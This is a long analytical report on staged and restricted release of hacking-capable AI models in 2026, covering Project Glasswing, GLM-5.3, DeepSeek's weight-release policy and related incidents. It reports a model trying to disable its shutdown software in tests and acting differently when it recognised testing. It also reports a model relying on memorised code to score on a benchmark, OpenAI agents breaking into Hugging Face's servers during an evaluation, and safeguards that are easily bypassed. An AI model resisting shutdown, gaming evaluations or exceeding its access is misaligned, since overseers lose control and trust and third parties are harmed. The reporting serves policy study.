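| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
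| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these flaws will never need a patch. No outside firm checked 3,225 of the reports, and maintainers sometimes decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. They may also fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic's counting has changed too, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reports turned out to describe the same flaws.

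Still, people are the bottleneck. The outside firms had reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws, and 94% of those they reviewed were real. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

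The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low patching rate. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. The hashes partly address this objection, since outsiders can check each report when it comes out, but they can't show that the unpublished reports are accurate.

The figures for partners are larger and harder to check. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws found in partners' systems between April and July. This total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The figure counts flaws found, so it doesn't measure how much safer the partners became.

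### Keeping the tool back instead of the flaw

In ordinary disclosure, the finder keeps one flaw secret while the vendor repairs it. Under Glasswing, Anthropic restricts access to a model that finds flaws, hoping that defenders will use it before attackers have one as good. Each flaw still goes through its own embargo, which can end once the vendor has patched it. The restriction on the model has no obvious end, because nobody knows how many more flaws it could find.

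A comparison with broken cryptography offers one way to decide when the restriction should end. Many programs used SHA-1, a method for producing hashes, to confirm that a file was genuine. In 2017 Google and a Dutch research institute produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an attacker could in principle pass off one file as another. They announced this at once but held back the code for 90 days. Programmers couldn't repair SHA-1 but could replace it with a stronger method.

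A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could follow a similar procedure. It would first find out what new harm the weights make possible, including after fine-tuning, then tell the people who could prevent that harm, help them prepare, and publish when they were ready. If the model added no serious danger, the developer could publish straight away. This appeals to people who disagree about open weights because they can argue about a particular harm and a particular defence.

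Unlike in security disclosure, the developer in this procedure can't set a deadline. If defences against some kind of attack take ten years, the developer has to keep the weights private for ten years. Defenders therefore don't face the pressure that makes 90-day deadlines work, so somebody else, probably a government, would have to make them hurry.

The stronger objection is that some dangers have no fix. People can't stop being vulnerable to a new virus the way programmers could stop using SHA-1. If a model could help someone design such a virus, waiting until society was ready might amount to a permanent ban on publishing that model. A ban may be the right decision, but the analogy with cryptography then adds little to it.

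Hacking falls in between. Most individual flaws can be fixed, so an early start for defenders has some value. But Mythos Preview found flaws in hundreds of projects, and each needed its own patch, whereas SHA-1 was a single algorithm to replace.

### A game between a developer, a defender and an attacker

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use game theory to work out how long a developer should restrict such a model. Their game has three players: an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses one of these policies:

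- give the new model to the defender and the attacker at once
- give it to the defender now and to the attacker after W weeks
- give it to neither

A player without the new model uses the previous one. The defender and the attacker then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weeks. Each takes one action a week, and a better model makes the action more likely to succeed. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it.

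An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. The damage each time is

damage = d × (1 − share of users who have installed the patch)

where d is the damage when nobody has the patch. Landolt and colleagues set d at 1. After the defender ships a patch, about 11% of users install it each week, so it takes nine weeks to reach everyone. They based this on an industry average of about 63 days to fix a known flaw.

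The extra steps are what put the defender at a disadvantage. If an action has a 25% chance of success each week, it takes four weeks on average. Adding up these average waits for a single flaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the old model and Mythos Preview as the new one, gives the following times:

| Policy | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| New model for both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
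| New model for the defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| New model for neither | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The defender finishes first only in the middle row, and these averages leave out attacks that start from the patch. When both sides get a better model, both speed up, but the attacker is ready sooner and users install patches no faster than before. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

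Waiting is costly for the developer, so its payoff is

payoff = defender's welfare − c × W

where the defender's welfare is mostly the damage avoided, and c is the cost of each week of delay. Restricted access beats the other two policies when the new model is a big enough improvement to get patches out first and a week's delay is cheap. As c rises, the best period gets shorter, until immediate release becomes the better choice.

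For Mythos Preview, with two flaws and c at 0.05, the best delay is 24 weeks, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate release, the defender gains 3.48, about the damage from three and a half weeks of attacks on unpatched users. Subtracting 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 for the delay leaves a net gain of 2.28. Attacks also become about a fifth less frequent.

The conclusion that a period of restricted access is best is more believable than the number of weeks. With one flaw instead of two, the best period is only about 12 weeks, and Glasswing deals with thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues also didn't measure the weekly chances of success, but had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark scores. When they varied the estimates at random, a period of restricted access remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases. They couldn't find public data for the cost of delay.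 They also assumed that defence takes more steps than attack, so it isn't very surprising that the defender benefits from starting first.

The game also has only one developer, so the attacker gets a better model only when that developer allows it. In 2026, however, other developers strongly influenced when the restriction stopped being useful.

### How long the head start lasted

The clearest end point for the defenders' head start is 28 August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's model, on a test of finding known flaws. The release came 143 days after the launch of Glasswing, 25 days short of the period Landolt and colleagues calculated, and some defenders had less than the full 143 days.

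| Defenders | Mythos access from | Head start before 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 7 April, for many a few weeks earlier | 143 days or more |
| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | 87 days at most |
| New applicants to the October programme | 6 October | None |

The head start could also have ended earlier. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which SecureWorld's *Alert* describes as the same underlying model with safeguards that send risky security requests to a safer one. An attacker who got past the safeguards would have had much of what the partners had, but at first only for three days. The US government then made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 for everyone. On 16 June Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which SecureWorld judged as good as Mythos at finding bugs. A government evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rated it lower, with hacking skills similar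 to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

GLM-5.3 may not have ended the head start completely, however. The test Axios cites measures how well a model finds flaws, while Anthropic was more worried about models exploiting them. A criminal group or an intelligence agency might also have had an equally good private model at any time, so 143 days is only an estimate of how long it took for such skills to become available to everyone.

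CAISI's comparison puts open models about four months behind in hacking, and GLM-5.3 came out a little under five months after Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That forecast now looks too slow, at least for finding flaws.

The head start was long enough to fix one flaw but not to work through the backlog. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If users then took 63 days to install the patch, as Landolt and colleagues assume, the full fix took 77 days. A flaw reported on 7 April would have been fixed everywhere by late June, but one reported after 12 June would still have been unpatched on some machines when GLM-5.3 came out.

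Even this is optimistic, because an average patching time presumably covers only flaws that have been patched. As of a count in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. A maintainer who took the full 90 days needed to receive the report by 30 May to finish before GLM-5.3, but Anthropic sent most of its reports after the May count. VulnCheck, a security company, warned that while flaws waited in Anthropic's queue, other people using AI would find many of them, including some attackers.

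### Who chooses the defenders

Anthropic chose the first partners itself, based on how many people an attack could harm. That criterion is sensible when few can have access, but it favours large organisations. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's complaint that a few closed-model companies controlled tools that smaller security teams and open-source developers also needed. Z.ai was promoting a competing product, but the complaint is fair. Maintainers could apply to use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic scanned many projects for them, but a small company that used their software had to wait for someone else to patch it.

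In a paper for Aspen Digital, Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the American cable company Comcast argue more broadly that individual AI developers should not decide who gets early access, even with good intentions. No developer knows all the equipment that telephone networks, power companies and banks use, so its choices will leave gaps. Early access may also give a company an advantage over its competitors, and those left out can't tell whether the reason was risk or a lack of connections.

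They propose a public set of rules called Responsible Advanced Access, modelled on coordinated disclosure. The rules would answer five questions:

1. Who is eligible, and how do they apply?
2. What must participants do in return, such as keeping the tool secure and sharing what they learn?
3. In what order do different groups get access?
4. Who brings companies and government together to coordinate it?
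5. What counts as misuse, and what happens to those responsible?

Security disclosure developed this way, from private arrangements to published standards, and the proposal would reveal no dangerous details. Comcast could benefit from such rules because they would probably favour the kind of network it runs. Anthropic's October programme partly addresses the first three questions. But Anthropic still decides most applications itself, and applicants for the top tier also depend on the US government's judgement. In April, the company had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

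Glasswing was also good for business. ITPro notes that some people saw the secrecy around Mythos partly as marketing. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were soon offering their own security models to large organisations that didn't want to miss out. Anthropic's partners, which included security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, could learn to use a tool that many of their competitors lacked. This doesn't prove that the danger was invented. Willison, who often argues for more openness, wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). But because the restriction has commercial benefits, Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of when it ends.

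### OpenAI's restricted access for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives vendors more control than Anthropic's policy does, because OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only if the vendor or maintainer agrees.

When OpenAI released its much stronger model GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted the model's hacking skills rather than the whole model. It first gave Astra to a limited group of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to its announcement. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give approved defenders fewer restrictions through Daybreak. Anthropic had adopted much the same arrangement in June, offering Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users.

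Delay does much less harm when only the dangerous skill is restricted, because everyone else can use the model for other work. In Landolt and colleagues' game, less harm from delay justifies a longer head start for defenders. But the public then has access to the same underlying model, and the head start depends on its refusals and filters. A reliable jailbreak could suddenly end that head start, whereas Mythos Preview had no public version to jailbreak.

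## GLM-5.3 in August 2026: weights held back for two weeks

The Chinese developer Z.ai also promised to restrict access to its model's hacking skills when it introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Selected partners would get the model first, and only verified users would get its most sensitive security functions. But unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, and did so on 28 August.

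Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The Standard carried the report.

### Fourteen days of hosted access

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". This was not entirely an accident. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had deliberately added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. It had not planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting them. (Moonshot removed tasks of this kind when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro.)

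These are Z.ai's own figures:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws in code and confirm that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Solve 869 attack-development tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 |

(The model card gives the last column as Claude Fable 5, while Reuters gives it as Mythos 5, the version without the security safeguards.)

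GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead on CyberGym could easily be chance, because it amounts to about 11 of the test's 1,507 tasks and Z.ai ran the test once. The rise from 39 to 130 on ExploitGym is much too large to be chance.

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, which included software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and refusal training. During that time, the model was available to partners and, according to SiliconANGLE, to subscribers of the GLM Coding Plan, Z.ai's subscription for programmers. The first stage was therefore closer to an ordinary hosted launch than to Project Glasswing.

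### Trusted access to a public file

Z.ai promised to restrict sensitive exploit functions to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai can enforce that restriction on its own servers, but after 28 August anyone could run the model without Z.ai's filters.

The restriction could have remained effective after publication if Z.ai had released a weaker version of the model and kept the stronger one on its servers, but the published version was evidently strong enough to make the restriction ineffective. The security company Irregular tested the official download on 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model card includes the exploit scores but does not mention trusted access.

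Trusted access can still affect people who don't want to run the model themselves. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says running it takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. A casual criminal might prefer to use Z.ai's website, where the filter applies. An organised group could rent suitable machines or find another company that hosts the model with fewer checks. Z.ai can only control how its own customers use GLM-5.3.

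### 2,436 flaws under embargo

On launch day Z.ai also opened a Security Disclosure Ledger, a public register of flaws found with its models. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the totals as of 18 August:

| Entries in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws found, in 269 open-source projects | 2,436 |
| Already disclosed | 53 |
| Still under embargo | 2,383 |
| In the more serious categories | 1,097 |

Axios and noze describe the flaws in the last figure as critical or high in severity, while My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* describes them as medium to high. A maintainer would usually treat a medium flaw as much less urgent than a critical one, so the ledger is less alarming under the second description.

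The company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the flaws, or 56%, to Z.ai, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted another 325. According to My Big Plunge, experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates before Z.ai counted them. If they did this carefully, the total is more comparable to Anthropic's count of reported flaws than to its much larger count of possible ones.

Only about 2% of the flaws were public at launch, which is not a bad sign during an embargo. Two weeks later, Z.ai weakened the embargo by publishing a model that could search the same projects again. The reports were still hidden, but anyone with enough computing power could now look for the flaws with a very similar tool.

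Clemens Lang, an engineer at Red Hat, argued on an open-source security mailing list that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer (Lang, 2026). If he is right, the embargo was weak from the start, and holding back the weights for longer would have protected it less than it seems. But Z.ai's subscribers were using a filtered service that could record their requests, so they could not search for flaws quite as freely as someone with the weights.

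A 90-day deadline starting on 14 August would have ended on 12 November, 76 days after Z.ai published the weights. The ledger totals don't show when Z.ai or its partners notified each project, and My Big Plunge describes the notifications as still under way at launch. noze's count dates from ten days before the weights came out, so it can't show how many flaws maintainers had fixed by the release.

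The two-week delay has a precedent in open-source security. In the same thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) says the longest acceptable embargo for flaws reported to the lists is 14 days. That can be enough for a single flaw when the right people are ready to fix it, but Z.ai's ledger listed an average of about nine flaws per project, and some of those projects presumably depend on a few volunteers.

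A maintainer who was notified on 14 August and took two weeks to patch a serious flaw, the average Anthropic reported, would have finished just as the weights came out, before most users had installed the fix. Z.ai had said the delay was for testing and strengthening the model, and had not promised that maintainers would be ready. To give them a real head start, it would have needed to wait longer or notify them much earlier.

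### Tests by CAISI, Anthropic and others

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and placed it about four months behind the best American models. The comparison included American models available only to vetted users, so the gap between the models ordinary users could get from each country was probably smaller.

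Anthropic published its own test results on 29 September. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%). A difference that small could be chance.

The rates are much lower than the 54.4% that Z.ai reported on the same benchmark because Anthropic counted only attacks that worked from beginning to end. Z.ai averaged how many stages of an attack the model completed, so an attempt that got halfway still earned credit.

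In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026). GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. These results are better evidence of a large improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 than of the size of the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also asked researchers to work with the model. With less than an hour of human attention and about a day of computation, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown browser flaws and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit after 20 minutes of human work and eight hours of computation, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The full model's size is therefore less of an obstacle to attackers than it first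 appears.

Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to bypass, including by altering the weights.

The company competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous. But its main findings have independent support. Anthropic said they broadly matched CAISI's assessment. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes work by Epoch AI, which doesn't sell language models. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox. Irregular reported that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

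Irregular also found a reason to doubt some scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the memorized original, but this doesn't work for real flaws nobody has noticed, because the original contains them too. Closed models also do this, so it doesn't necessarily inflate GLM-5.3's scores relative to its rivals'. The browser attacks are still more convincing evidence than high scores on familiar code.

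### Small defenders and the Hugging Face break-in

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to people left out of programmes such as Glasswing. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones. It also reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans a company's code for flaws. The company promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model under its Open Source Shield programme.

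Z.ai could have made all of these useful offers without publishing the weights. A small team would probably find a scanning service easier to use than a model with 753 billion parameters. Public weights matter more when a defender can't send confidential code to another company, or when that company's filters interfere with the work.

Hugging Face ran into the second problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into its servers during a security evaluation. Its staff tried to study the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face then switched to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2.

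Investigating an attack often means asking what malicious code does, and a filter based only on the request may misclassify the investigator as an attacker. Vetted access would have helped if Hugging Face had already had it. But a company under attack can't wait for someone to review its application, and in this case one of the companies that could have granted access was also responsible for the agents.

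Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has a commercial interest in them.

The incident is still a good reason to have a capable open-weight model available in an emergency. It is a weaker reason to release GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face managed with a model that Z.ai had already published. A better model would help defenders somewhat, but one successful investigation isn't enough to show whether it would help them more than it would help attackers.

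In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged governments not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

### The October flaws

In late October, several serious security problems became public within a week, and people in the field began to call this "Black October". The table is based on Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

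| Problem | Fixed or contained | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in the web language PHP | 21 October | Widespread attempts and some confirmed break-ins |
| A flaw in Brotli, Google's compression software | 21 October | Some exploitation, with few public details |
| Four flaws in Plex Media Server | Early August | Installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| A flaw in GitLab with the highest severity score | 21 October | No publicly reported exploitation |
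| Compromised keys at the certificate company eMudhra | 17 October | No confirmed misuse |

The cases have little in common beyond the date, so their timing is weak evidence for blaming GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for less than two months. Plex had fixed its flaws in early August, before Z.ai announced the model. As The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out, a newly disclosed flaw also hasn't necessarily been used in an attack.

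AI's role is clearest in the discovery of PHP2Shell, where the models named were closed. Calif, the firm that found the Java flaw, discovered the PHP flaws and built exploits in early August, partly with OpenAI's tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the flaws independently with AI. Three separate discoveries in a few months are good evidence for Lang's view that a flaw one team finds with AI is one others will soon find too.

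Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that details leaked before the PHP developers had released a patch, and that volunteers had to hurry to finish it. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the official disclosure and could not explain how the attacker knew what to do. Attackers later took control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Dream Research, which reported that campaign, saw signs of AI-assisted tools but had no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

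Hacktron then tested how well models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. The leading closed models took hours to do this, and the open models it tried failed. Hacktron expects this gap to narrow. For now, the result makes it less likely that an open-weight model wrote the PHP exploit, although an attacker may have had better tools or more skill than Hacktron's testers.

### What investigators have traced to open models

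The evidence that attackers have used DeepSeek, another Chinese developer's open-weight model, is much better. On 29 October the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, a hacking group linked to China. The group used ARTEX, a program that connects language models to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries and telephone companies.

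CrowdStrike is more certain about some parts of this account than others:

- It confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in at nine organisations.
- It put the number of compromised targets at about 140, but this includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence.
- It identified DeepSeek as the main model but couldn't identify a second one.
- It recovered instructions in Chinese from a human operator, so the agents were not running the campaign alone.

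The AI mostly made the attackers faster. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person typing commands might manage 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's assessment that such tools let small teams attack many organisations at once. A group can get this advantage from a cheap model that is only moderately good at hacking.

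Researchers at the Taiwanese company TeamT5 had reached a similar conclusion in August. They told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers liked DeepSeek because it was cheap and had weak safeguards, and that they had seen no attacks using Kimi K3, which is more capable but expensive. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* also describes attacks that used Claude Code and ChatGPT. TeamT5 said state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. However, it could not always identify the model used, and the groups may have grown for other reasons.

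It is also unclear how much Vapor Panda needed public weights. The published accounts of CrowdStrike's findings don't establish whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for a hosted service, whose operator could have closed the account. ARTEX can also use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and, by the time of its report, 126 in October. Easier access to strong open-weight models could have contributed to the increase, but so could the spread of ARTEX, a program that Google had seen several groups use since late August. Its author withdrew it in October because of the misuse, but this did little to stop people who already had copies.

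A few weeks before the October flaws, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had changed since Z.ai published GLM-5.3. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April. On 30 October he largely stood by this but was more nervous, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

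Lambert is right that the worst predictions had not come true, but two months is a short time to judge, because victims often discover break-ins late. Z.ai also has no record of what people do with downloaded copies, so investigators may learn which model an attacker used only if they recover the attacker's files, as CrowdStrike did with Vapor Panda.

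## DeepSeek's policy of December 2026: written conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm on a very large scale. Five weeks earlier, CrowdStrike had reported that Vapor Panda had used a DeepSeek model to break into organisations. The summary sets conditions for every future model DeepSeek considers releasing, whereas Z.ai had delayed the weights of a single model, GLM-5.3. It also describes circumstances in which DeepSeek would not publish a model's weights at all.

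Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the summary was already gone from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, and quotes from copies others had saved. It gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may still follow the policy internally, but the removal makes it harder to hold the company to it.

### Two decisions for each model

DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk:

- large-scale cyberattacks
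- chemical and biological weapons, including whether a model makes them easier to design, obtain or use
- harmful manipulation, by persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or important decision-makers
- loss of control, in which an AI system departs from its goals and people can no longer correct it or shut it down

DeepSeek decides separately, for each model, whether to offer it as a hosted service and whether to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that permission to host a model does not include permission to publish its weights. A customer might therefore be able to use a new model through DeepSeek's website but never download it.

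Before publishing weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, because people who download the model won't have them. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026), the fullest account of the policy, lists three questions for the tests: what the model can do, whether it tends to do those things, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

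The second question is hard to answer for a model that anyone can download. In October, the Chinese company Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by warning it that it was about to be shut down. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026), the model tried to disable the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. DeepSeek can add that instruction to its own service, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave it out. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

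### One model in three tiers

For each risk area, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers, L1 to L3, by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models overall, which are mostly hosted, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The scores below are for an invented model, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability or tendency.

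| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 80 | 60 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 60 | 75 | 76 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 50 | 38 | L1 |

The model is below the strongest open-weight model in two areas, so it is in L1 for both. If it passes the ordinary safety assessments, those two areas do not prevent DeepSeek from publishing the weights.

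In cyberattacks the model is L2, because it beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading hosted one. DeepSeek then has to carry out a red-line analysis, which compares the remaining risk with a level the company has decided not to accept. It must also apply its safeguards strictly, prefer those that still work after release, test the model without filters, and consider releasing it in stages. An internal ethics committee has to approve the release.

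The new model scores slightly higher than the leading hosted model on manipulation, so it is L3 in that area. A red-line analysis is again necessary, but now DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis finds "an internally documented margin of safety", as quoted in *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* (Faisal, 2026). The model's low score on biological weapons does not offset its high score on manipulation.

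Inc. Russia reports that if the margin is too small, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. For example, it could train and test a less persuasive version, much as Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. It could also offer the original only as a hosted service, if the separate assessment for hosting allowed it.

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The range of members is sensible, but all the regular ones seem to work for the company that would benefit from the release.

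### A reference point that other companies move

Comparing models is a practical test because DeepSeek only has to check whether its model scores higher than another, not work out what benchmark score corresponds to a serious danger. Outsiders can run many of the same benchmarks and estimate the tier. They could not do this with OpenAI's private threshold for gpt-oss, or with Thinking Machines' plan, which had no stop conditions.

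The tier can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark, though. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 would have been L3 on finding software flaws but only L2 on exploiting them. The tier also depends on which hosted models DeepSeek counts as leading. If it includes those available only to vetted users, a new model has to be more capable to reach L3.

The larger problem is that any judgement of marginal risk depends on a baseline that moves. Suppose another company publishes a model that scores 62 on cyberattacks. The invented model, at 60, drops from L2 to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis in that area, although nothing about it has changed. If a new hosted model scores 78 on manipulation, the invented model also drops from L3 to L2 in that area.

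Red lines are supposed to set a limit that does not depend on competitors. They can do this in L2 and L3, but not in L1, which does not require a red-line analysis. Once any developer has published a model beyond one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one as L1 without checking it against that line. Requiring the analysis in every tier would prevent this. It would take more work, but DeepSeek could keep the analysis short for models that are obviously far below the line.

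DeepSeek seems to have considered how small increases in risk add up. Cheng reports that its risk estimates record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to a risk, along with the risk's likelihood, severity and uncertainty. This would let the committee see the total effect of a series of small steps, although recording the total doesn't by itself stop the next release.

### How large is a safety margin?

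DeepSeek takes its five red lines from the second version of a risk framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI. The framework defines each red line by where someone uses the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. For example, a red line for hacking might describe a small criminal group that can use the model to break into hospital networks without expert help.

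A red line of this kind describes a situation, so it is hard to measure how far a model is from crossing it. An engineer can say that a lift cable rated for one tonne will hold ten. DeepSeek has no similar unit for the distance between its model and a successful attack on a hospital, so whether a margin is sufficient is a matter of judgement. The company is fairly open about this, describing its red lines as prudential commitments that rest on expert judgement where no consensus exists, and it expects to update them. That is reasonable in a young field, but it means DeepSeek can change both the limit and the reference models.

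The public may not see the analysis behind a margin, but DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release, including a summary of the test results, any outside evaluations and its reasons for the decision. If it keeps that promise, it will do much better than has been usual in China. An analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models (about 31) from nine leading Chinese developers.

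Outsiders have also begun to test DeepSeek's models. Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November, but DeepSeek had commissioned it, and Concordia had helped write the framework behind the red lines. Fangcun says it accepted no money, free computing or internal access from any developer for its October tests. Both assessments came out before the policy. No one has reported an outside check of the tier DeepSeek gave a model or of how it measured a safety margin.

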